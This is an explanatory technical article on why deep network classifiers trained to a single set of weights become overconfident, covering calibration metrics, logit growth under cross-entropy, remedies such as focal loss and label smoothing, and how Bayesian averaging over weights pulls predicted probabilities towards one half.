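# Overconfidence in deep networks trained to a single set of weights, and whether Bayesian averaging reduces it

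## Confidence, calibration and the distribution over weights

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers, often millions of them, that are adjusted during training. Standard training produces a single set of weights, and many networks trained this way are overconfident, meaning that they assign probabilities near 1 to answers that are wrong far more often than those probabilities imply. Overconfidence matters when decisions depend on the probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose image network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle lies ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors, but it can only do so if the network's confidence reflects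 how likely its answer is to be correct.

A possible remedy from Bayesian statistics is to keep a probability distribution over weight settings, instead of a single setting, and average their predictions. This should lower the network's confidence where plausible settings disagree.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. With two classes one logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability of one of them:

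$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, a logit of 5 gives 0.993 and a logit of 10 gives 0.99995. The curve flattens at both ends, and a probability out there is saturated: so close to 0 or 1 that it leaves almost no room for error. With $K$ classes the softmax function does the same job:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.936, is its confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted class alone but raises the confidence to 0.997. Confidence therefore depends on the overall size of the logits, and accuracy does not. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, exploits this by dividing all logits by one number chosen on held-out data.)

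Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Neither formula guarantees that predictions given a probability of 0.936 are right about 94 times in 100, so one has to check this against data.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the predictions a calibrated classifier makes at 80%, about 80% are right. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ the confidence and $Y$ the true class, perfect calibration means

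$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

No finite test set can verify this for every value of $p$. The usual practice is to sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and to compare, within each group, the average confidence with the fraction that is right. A plot of the fraction right against the confidence is a reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier traces the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it, and an underconfident one lies above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

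$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \bigr|$$

Here group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions and has accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. Eight invented predictions from a two-class classifier illustrate the formula.

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome | Probability given to the true class | Minus its natural logarithm |
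|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | right | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.70 | right | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.70 | right | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.95 | right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.96 | right | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.99 | wrong | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Predictions 1 to 4 form one group and 5 to 8 another. The low-confidence group has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.75, so it is underconfident by 0.10. The high-confidence group has an average confidence of 0.95 and the same accuracy, so it is overconfident by 0.20. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. An ECE depends somewhat on the grouping. If all eight predictions were in a single group, with average confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.75, the ECE would be only 0.05, because opposite errors cancel inside a group.

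The last column leads to the other standard measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The NLL for the eight predictions is 0.87, and prediction 8 accounts for two thirds of it. A classifier that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.69. This classifier was right six times out of eight but scores worse, only because it made one mistake at 0.99 confidence. If it had made the same mistake at 0.90, the NLL would have been 0.58.

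In expectation, only the true conditional probabilities minimise the NLL, so a classifier needs both accuracy and calibration to score well on it. ECE does not reward accuracy in itself. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) points out that a useless classifier that gives each of $K$ classes the probability $1/K$, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated when the classes are equally common.

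### How well calibrated networks are

In the best-known example of overconfidence, Guo and colleagues trained a 32-layer Wide ResNet, an image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Its average confidence on test images was 87%, but its accuracy was 72% (summarised in Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*). The ECE was 15.0%, equal to the difference between those two averages. This can only happen if practically every group of predictions was overconfident, because gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel in the difference between the averages but not in the ECE. A five-layer LeNet, a much older design, got only 55% of the same test images right but had an ECE of 4.9%. The Wide ResNet still had the better NLL (1.34 against 1.66), because its higher accuracy more than made up for its worse calibration.

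These figures are for networks from 2017, and the pattern has since changed more than once. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some later image models, including Vision Transformers, were much better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that a group of still newer models was underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038.

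Language models are also classifiers, because at each step they apply a softmax over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five model families 22,267 factual questions and used the average token probability of each answer as its confidence. The base models, trained only to predict text, had ECEs between 0.017 and 0.097, while their instruction-tuned versions, trained further to behave as assistants, had ECEs between 0.262 and 0.400. The effect is probably not this large on every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions and found that calibration was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three.

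Other studies ask a model to state its confidence as a number, which is a different quantity from a softmax output. On one image task, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found most models of June 2026 overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading models of July ranged from about 6 points underconfident to 3 points overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated. Overconfidence in neural networks evidently varies with how people train them and what they test them on.

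### Prior, likelihood and posterior

One explanation starts from the single setting of weights. A training set rarely singles out one setting of a large network; many settings fit the same examples and still differ on new ones. Bayesian inference describes this with a probability distribution over the weights $w$. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution before any data, in practice often a broad Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have been taken into account:

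$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To classify a new input $x$, one averages the predicted probabilities of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The sum on the right approximates the integral using $S$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ drawn from the posterior. If four such draws give a class the probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, the averaged probability is 0.71. Averaging the four weight settings instead would produce a fifth network, whose probability for the class could differ from 0.71.

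The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, but the integral is hard to compute because it has one dimension for every weight in the network. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) gives 30 million weights as an example. Drawing exact samples from a posterior that large would take an impractical amount of computation, so practitioners use an approximate distribution and hope that the resulting average is close to the exact one.

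Bayesian averaging also assumes that one setting of the weights is correct, and the average includes other settings only because the data have not yet ruled them out. As data accumulate, the posterior contracts and the average approaches the prediction of a single network. If no setting describes the data well, this contraction does not make the prediction reliable. Huang therefore says the calibration benefits of Bayesian methods depend on a well-specified model, meaning one flexible enough to contain the truth.

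### Ordinary training as a point mass

Standard training fits into this picture as an extreme case. Take minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule, with a Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ on every weight:

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2 s^2} + \text{constant}$$

The sum over examples is the cross-entropy loss that nearly every classifier is trained to minimise, which equals the NLL on the training set times $n$. The squared term is the penalty on large weights known as weight decay, and a narrower prior makes it stronger. Minimising the sum of the two terms gives the weights $\hat{w}$ with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A deep network's posterior has many peaks, called modes, so gradient descent on this objective may settle near one that is not the highest.

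The network then classifies new inputs with $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$. The Bayesian model average would give the same result if the posterior put all its probability on $\hat{w}$, so Wilson describes classical training as approximate Bayesian inference with a point mass for a posterior. The prior in the formula does not change this. A flat prior, for example, does not affect where the peak lies, but it can greatly affect the average, which also depends on the rest of the posterior.

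In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) explain that the point mass is harmless when the posterior is sharply peaked and the predictions barely vary over the region where it has its mass. They argue that modern networks usually fail this condition, since people fit millions of weights to thousands of examples and the low-loss regions contain networks that make different predictions on test data. Wilson calls the neglect of this variation a key reason for miscalibration. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the observed overconfidence it explains. The point mass cannot be the only influence, because ConvNeXt also predicts with a single setting of weights and is underconfident.

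### Noisy labels and limited data

A predicted probability below 1 can be right for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when labels are noisy or classes overlap. If seven in ten annotators call a blurred photograph a cat and three call it a dog, then 0.7 is the correct probability of the label "cat", and more photographs like it would not raise the correct probability to 1. A single network can express this uncertainty through its softmax. The second reason is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle which weights are right. The posterior over weights represents epistemic uncertainty, and replacing the posterior with a point mass on one set of weights sets that uncertainty to zero.

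The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can make apparent noise predictable. For example, a second photograph from another angle might settle whether an animal is a cat. The choice of function also matters, as the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows with a straight line fitted to data that follow a parabola. Someone who considers only straight lines will count the leftover error as irreducible, even though fitting a curve would reduce it. But the split doesn't always depend on the model, at least in fundamental physics, where *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026)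 points to randomness built into the theory itself.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a simple example to show that this depends on which data is added. Inputs can be 0 or 1, and every training example is at 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at 1 was set by a single hidden coin toss, independent of everything at 0. A million more examples at 0 would leave the uncertainty at 1 at one bit, but a single labelled example at 1 would remove it.

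### Ordinary, shifted and distant inputs

What we can expect of a classifier's confidence on a test input thus depends on where the input lies relative to the training data. Ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The Wide ResNet's 87% and 72% are for such inputs, where one can measure calibration on held-out examples and correct it.

Under distribution shift, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, though the classes usually stay the same. The test photographs may have blur or digital noise, for example, or may have been collected later or chosen for their difficulty. A network that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs may be poorly calibrated on these. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet's classes, Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that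 of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The newer networks improved partly because they began underconfident. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which moved their confidence closer to their accuracy.

An input far from all training data often belongs to none of the known classes, as when a network trained only on animals is given a chest X-ray. Every available answer is then wrong, but softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the $K$ animal classes, so confidence cannot match accuracy. At best, the network spreads the probability almost evenly, which keeps its confidence close to $1/K$.

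## Why training makes a network sure of its mistakes

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, but the cross-entropy loss also depends on how much larger it is than the others. A network that classifies every training example correctly still has a loss above zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights to reduce it. At that stage, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than one always reduces the loss. This raises the network's confidence on the training examples, but also on the test inputs that it gets wrong.

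### Growth after the last training error

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, write the vector of logits $f$ as a length times a direction:

$$f = \lVert f \rVert \cdot \hat{f}$$

The direction $\hat{f}$ determines the predicted class, and the length $\lVert f \rVert$ affects only the confidence. If the predicted class is correct, lengthening the vector lowers the loss. The logits of 4, 1 and 0 used earlier give a loss of 0.066 when the first class is correct. Doubling them reduces the loss to 0.003 and tripling them reduces it to 0.0001, but no finite factor brings it to zero.

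A model with a single weight $w$ shows how fast the weights grow. Suppose the only training input is 1 and its label is positive, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w})$. Gradient descent then increases $w$ at a rate of $1/(1+e^{w})$, which is close to $e^{-w}$ once $w$ is large. After training time $t$, the weight is approximately $\log t$, so it grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. At $t = 100$ the weight is about 4.6 and the probability of the correct label is 0.99. At $t = 10{,}000$ they are about 9.2 and 0.9999.

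Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. With a small enough step size, gradient descent then follows

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The training loss falls like $1/t$. The direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat{w}$ much more slowly, with an error of order $1/\log t$, so accuracy on new data can keep improving long after the model classifies every training example correctly. But if at least one validation example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary,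 the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$, because the loss on a misclassified example is roughly proportional to the length of the weight vector.

The theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer after the units' activation pattern has stopped changing. Soudry and colleagues also ran an experiment on an ordinary deep network. They trained a convolutional network without regularisation for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

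| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the number of errors fell by over a quarter. If nearly all of the final loss came from the misclassified images, the average loss on each of them was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of around two in a million for the true class. Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop training, since the classifier may still be getting more accurate. That is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the later network is worse for anyone who relies on its probabilities.

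### One factor for right and wrong inputs

A small example separates the effect of scale from everything else. Take a two-class classifier, and let the margin of an input be its logit in favour of the true class, so that a negative margin means a wrong prediction. Suppose 90% of test inputs have margin +1 and 10% have margin −1, and multiply all logits by a factor $s$. The average loss is then

$$\text{NLL}(s) = 0.9 \log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{s})$$

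| $s$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Loss on a right input | Loss on a wrong input | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.90 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.197 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 1.000 |

The classifier makes the same decisions in every row. It is underconfident at $s = 1$, calibrated at $s = 2.197$ and overconfident above that. On the inputs it misclassifies, its confidence rises from 0.731 at $s = 1$ to 0.99995 at $s = 10$, where those inputs account for almost all of the NLL.

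Differentiating the formula shows why the minimum is where it is:

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{ds} = \sigma(s) - 0.9$$

The slope is confidence minus accuracy. On the test inputs, increasing $s$ lowers the loss until confidence reaches 90% and raises it after that. On a training set that the classifier gets entirely right, accuracy is 1, so the slope is $\sigma(s) - 1$, which is negative for every $s$. Minimising the training loss therefore moves confidence towards 100%, because the training loss contains no information about the 10% of test inputs that the classifier will get wrong.

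Larger logits are thus not harmful in themselves. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) argues more generally that confidence always rises with the margin of the predicted class, but calibration gets worse only when confidence grows without a matching gain in correctness.

Cross-entropy is a sound measure of probabilities, because with unlimited data its minimum lies at the true conditional probabilities. Overconfidence arises because the training sample is finite, and a flexible network can separate it perfectly even where the classes overlap. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) gives this explanation for classifiers whose outputs drift towards 0 and 1. In that paper a simulator generates fresh examples throughout training, which is impossible with a fixed collection of labelled photographs. Even so, the paper describes calibration after training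 as essential.

### Which test images cause the damage

In the example, all wrong inputs have the same margin and only the scale changes. Real training also changes which inputs are wrong. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the gradient steps, by a factor of ten after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. At each epoch they computed the average NLL and the average entropy of the predicted probabilities, separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes and zero when one class has all of it.

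The negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the training set broadly fell throughout training, but the test NLL rose markedly after epoch 150, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose with it. The rise in test NLL came entirely from the misclassified images, since the average NLL of the correctly classified ones kept falling. The entropy of the predictions fell in both groups, so the network put more and more probability on wrong classes for the images it misclassified.

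Selection could explain part of this. The test error fell from 7.34% at epoch 151 to 4.95% at the end, and the images still misclassified by then are presumably the harder ones. The average loss per mistake would then rise even if the predictions on those images had not changed. But selection cannot explain why the NLL over all test images rose. Correcting a mistake lowers the NLL, so the loss on the remaining mistakes must have increased.

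By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, yet over the next 50 epochs more training images moved into the highest confidence group. At the end of training, 95.9% of test predictions had a confidence above 99%, but only 96.7% of these were right, where a calibrated network would be right on at least 99%. The errors among them made up nearly two thirds of the network's test mistakes. Dividing all logits by 2.5 reduced the ECE from 4.35% to 1.35%, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits.

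Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the loss. If $p$ is the probability of the true class, focal loss replaces $-\log p$ with

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

The extra factor in focal loss shrinks the gradient for examples on which the network is already confident. With $\gamma = 3$ and $p = 0.9$, the gradient for the last layer is 0.4% of its size under cross-entropy. Early in training, the last-layer weights were smaller under cross-entropy than under focal loss, but they became larger between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

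With $\gamma = 3$ the final ECE was 1.48% instead of 4.35%, though the test error was slightly higher (5.25% compared with 4.95%). On CIFAR-100 the same change reduced a ResNet-50's ECE from 17.5% to 5.1% and also slightly reduced its error. This is better evidence than weights and ECE rising together, because here the experimenters weakened the supposed cause and the effect shrank. But the result does not hold everywhere. In a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, and the best correction was to double the logits, a sign that the network had become underconfident.

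A further demonstration in the same paper is less convincing. It uses logistic regression with two weights, because batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a deep network, makes the size of the weights in early layers hard to interpret. Cross-entropy and focal loss gave the same decision boundary, but cross-entropy gave larger weights and a confidence above 90% on almost all misclassified points. However, 10% of the labels were flipped at random, so a confidence of about 90% is correct for points well away from the boundary. The demonstration shows that the loss can change confidence without changing decisions, but not that the cross-entropy solution is badly overconfident.

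### Measuring the logits

The length of the logit vector is easier to interpret than the size of the weights, and Wei and colleagues measured it directly. They trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with weight decay. The average length grew during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. It was 12.80 for the CIFAR-10 images and 10.91 for the house numbers. With ten classes, a vector of length 10.91 allows a confidence of up to 0.9999. Most of the growth that lowers the loss on training images thus carries over to images for which every available answer is wrong. (Inputs far from the data have a further problem, which comes up with the Gaussian approximation.)

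The same researchers then changed the loss so that longer logit vectors no longer lower it, by dividing each vector by its own length before applying cross-entropy. The average logit length for CIFAR-10 images dropped to 1.48 and accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE rose from 3.20% to 66.95%. Logits this short cannot produce high confidence, so the network's average confidence was near 28% even though it was right about 95% of the time. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% of the cross-entropy network after the same treatment. Stopping logit growth does not by itself calibrate the network, because the scale of the logits still has to be set so that confidence matches accuracy on new inputs.

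More recent experiments mostly confirm the account. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) compared predictions on test images at epochs 50, 150, 250 and 350, and found that by the last epoch networks trained with cross-entropy often assigned nearly 100% confidence even to wrong predictions. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) attributes much of the problem to the final layer, which keeps training after the features it receives have mostly stopped changing.

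The most direct test is in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025), which removes from each gradient the part that points along the current weights. In networks where scaling up the weights only scales up the logits, this blocks steps that would raise confidence without changing the predictions. A simplified version provably converges to points where the loss can be reduced further only by scaling up the logits, not by improving the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent with a lower test loss and less overconfidence.

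These experiments used image classifiers, and overfitting is not a fully established cause of overconfidence in general. *h-calibration* (2025) still describes the link as hypothesised or empirically observed. Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence in logistic regression on data that were not separable, with far more examples than weights.

### What limits the growth

Weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit, because at some point the penalty on larger weights outweighs the reduction in loss. In the one-weight model above, a weight decay of 0.0005, the value in Wei and colleagues' experiment, stops $w$ at about 5.8, where the confidence is 0.997. This limit depends on the strength of the penalty, not on how often the network is wrong on new inputs. Guo and colleagues found that weight decay improves calibration, and Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that this may be because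 it limits the size of the weights.

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but in the example, keeping a distribution over the scale $s$ instead of a single value would not solve the problem. If 50,000 training examples all have margin $s$, their joint likelihood is about $e^{-336}$ at $s = 5$ and 0.10 at $s = 10$. Even a standard normal prior on $s$, which favours 5 over 10 by a factor of $e^{37.5}$, cannot make up that difference. Because the classifier makes no mistakes on the training data, those data rule out modest confidence almost completely. Any reduction in confidence on misclassified inputs from Bayesian averaging must therefore come mainly from weight settings whose logits point in different directions, and which hence predict different classes.

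Early stopping limits how large the logits grow, but it also reduces accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the best ECE on validation data, epoch 151, the network had a test ECE of 1.69% and an error of 7.34%. Training to the end gave an ECE of 4.35% and an error of 4.95%. Because calibration depends so much on the stopping point, *Socrates Loss* (2026) argues that methods that modify training should be assessed across epochs, not only at the last one.

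Label smoothing changes the targets instead. With ten classes, it might assign 0.9 to the labelled class and split the remaining 0.1 among the other nine. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 81$, about 4.4, and a larger gap raises the loss. According to *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022), label smoothing, focal loss and explicit penalties on confidence all approximate the same constraint, which pulls the gaps between the largest logit and the others towards zero. Zero gaps would give every class the same probability regardless of the network's actual accuracy, so each of these methods can make the network underconfident.

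The square loss overcorrects and leaves networks underconfident. In its standard form it trains the correct logit towards 1 and the others towards 0, so even a perfect fit with ten classes gives a softmax confidence of only 0.23. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) reports that networks trained on handwritten digits reached 97.7% accuracy with either loss, but had an ECE of 1.6% with cross-entropy and 75.0% with the square loss. The loss proposed in the paper, squentropy, adds to cross-entropy a squared penalty on the logits of the wrong classes. It had the lowest ECE of the three in 26 of 32 tasks, including CIFAR-100, where a Wide ResNet had an ECE of 10.9% with squentropy and 17.9% with cross-entropy.

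### Differences between architectures

Logit growth cannot explain all the differences between trained networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image models from 16 families and found most of them slightly overconfident on ordinary test images. The exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident and the only family trained with label smoothing. In a separate experiment, label smoothing improved the ECE of another EfficientNet before temperature scaling, but after temperature scaling, the version trained without smoothing had the best ECE. Label smoothing had lowered confidence on all predictions, which temperature scaling can do more precisely by dividing the logits by a single number.

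Pretraining is earlier training on another, usually larger dataset. In the same study, pretraining on more images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration, although it might be expected to improve calibration by reducing overfitting. The study used BiT, a family of residual networks, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest model's ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Pretraining for longer improved accuracy but made calibration slightly worse, the same trade-off as in early stopping.

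Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, two designs without convolutions, remained better calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy even after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling removes any error in the overall scale of the logits, so this advantage must come from something else. Model size and pretraining did not explain it. The study's results suggest that architecture does, but they do not show which feature is responsible. Within most model families, larger models were more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated.

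Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in newer models such as ConvNeXt, a further departure from the older pattern. Unchecked logit growth would make these models overconfident, so something in how they were built or trained must more than offset it. Label smoothing is one possible cause, given its effect on the EfficientNets.

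## How averaging over weights changes a predicted probability

With two classes, the weights affect an input's predicted probability only through its logit $z$. The Bayesian model average over millions of weights therefore reduces to an average over one number, and depends on how $z$ varies across the posterior. If plausible weight settings all give the input nearly the same logit, averaging leaves the predicted probability almost unchanged.

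### The averaging formula

Suppose the logit is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. This holds exactly when only the last layer's weights vary and their distribution is Gaussian, because the logit is then a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers. For a whole network it is an approximation, and the value of $v$ depends on how one approximates the posterior. The averaged probability is

$$\bar{p} = \int \sigma(z)\, \mathcal{N}(z; m, v)\, dz$$

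This integral has no exact closed form. The usual approximation goes back to *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures* (Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen, 1990) and *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992):

$$\bar{p} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

The derivation replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi(\lambda z)$, a similar S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is easier to average. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. At zero, the sigmoid has slope $1/4$ and $\Phi(\lambda z)$ has slope $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the slopes match if $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8} \approx 0.627$. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) matches them at zero because that is the decision boundary, where the probability changes fastest. The fit is worse further from zero. At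 $z = 4$, the sigmoid is 0.982 and the substitute is 0.994.

Now let $X$ be a standard Gaussian variable independent of $z$. For a given $z$, $\Phi(\lambda z)$ is the probability that $X < \lambda z$. Averaging over $z$ gives the overall probability that $X - \lambda z$ is negative. This difference is itself Gaussian, with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1 + \lambda^2 v$, so

$$\int \Phi(\lambda z)\, \mathcal{N}(z; m, v)\, dz = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 v}}\right)$$

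The last step applies the substitution in reverse, turning $\Phi(\lambda a)$ back into $\sigma(a)$. With $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$ this is the formula above.

The errors of the two substitutions partly cancel, and at $v = 0$ they cancel completely. Crooks (2007), in *Logistic approximation to the logistic-normal integral*, found that the approximation's absolute error stays below 0.02 for every $m$ and $v$. Replacing the integral with a weighted sum of 20 to 30 sigmoid values is more precise, and practically exact. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, compared the approximation with the weighted sum on models that predict death after a heart attack and found nearly identical performance.

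### Why the average moves towards one half

The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so a fall in the logit costs more probability than an equal rise adds. Starting from a logit of 4, a rise of 2 lifts the probability from 0.982 to 0.998, but a fall of 2 lowers it to 0.881. The average of the two outcomes is 0.939. For a shift of any size $d$ in both directions, the average is exactly

$$\frac{\sigma(m+d) + \sigma(m-d)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\sinh m}{\cosh m + \cosh d}$$

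Here $\sinh m = (e^m - e^{-m})/2$ and $\cosh d = (e^d + e^{-d})/2$. At $d = 0$ the right-hand side equals $\sigma(m)$. As $d$ grows, $\cosh d$ grows too, and the average moves towards one half without reaching it. A Gaussian consists of such pairs of equal and opposite shifts, so averaging $\sigma$ over it always gives a value between one half and $\sigma(m)$.

Averaging moves a predicted probability toward one half, so it raises the prediction for a rare outcome. Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted a model to 500 heart-attack patients and applied it to a low-risk 61-year-old. The single best set of coefficients gave a 3.2% risk of death, and averaging the predicted risk over the posterior gave 3.6%.

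For an input with a mean logit of 4, the effect depends on the variance as follows. The losses are calculated from the probability given by the formula.

| Logit variance $v$ | Rescaled logit | Probability from the formula | Exact integral | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 3.39 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.033 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.153 | 1.95 |

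A single network gives all three inputs a logit of 4, which is a confidence of 0.982. After averaging, a system that acts on its own only when confidence is above 0.9 would act on the input with $v = 1$ and refer the one with $v = 10$ to a person. Temperature scaling cannot separate these two inputs, because their logits are equal and it divides both by the same number.

Lowering confidence helps only where mistakes are common enough. Going from $v = 0$ to $v = 10$ reduces the loss on each wrong prediction by 2.06 and increases the loss on each right one by 0.13, so it lowers the average loss only if more than about 6% of the predictions on such inputs are wrong. Averaging with a large variance on inputs that the network nearly always gets right makes the network underconfident.

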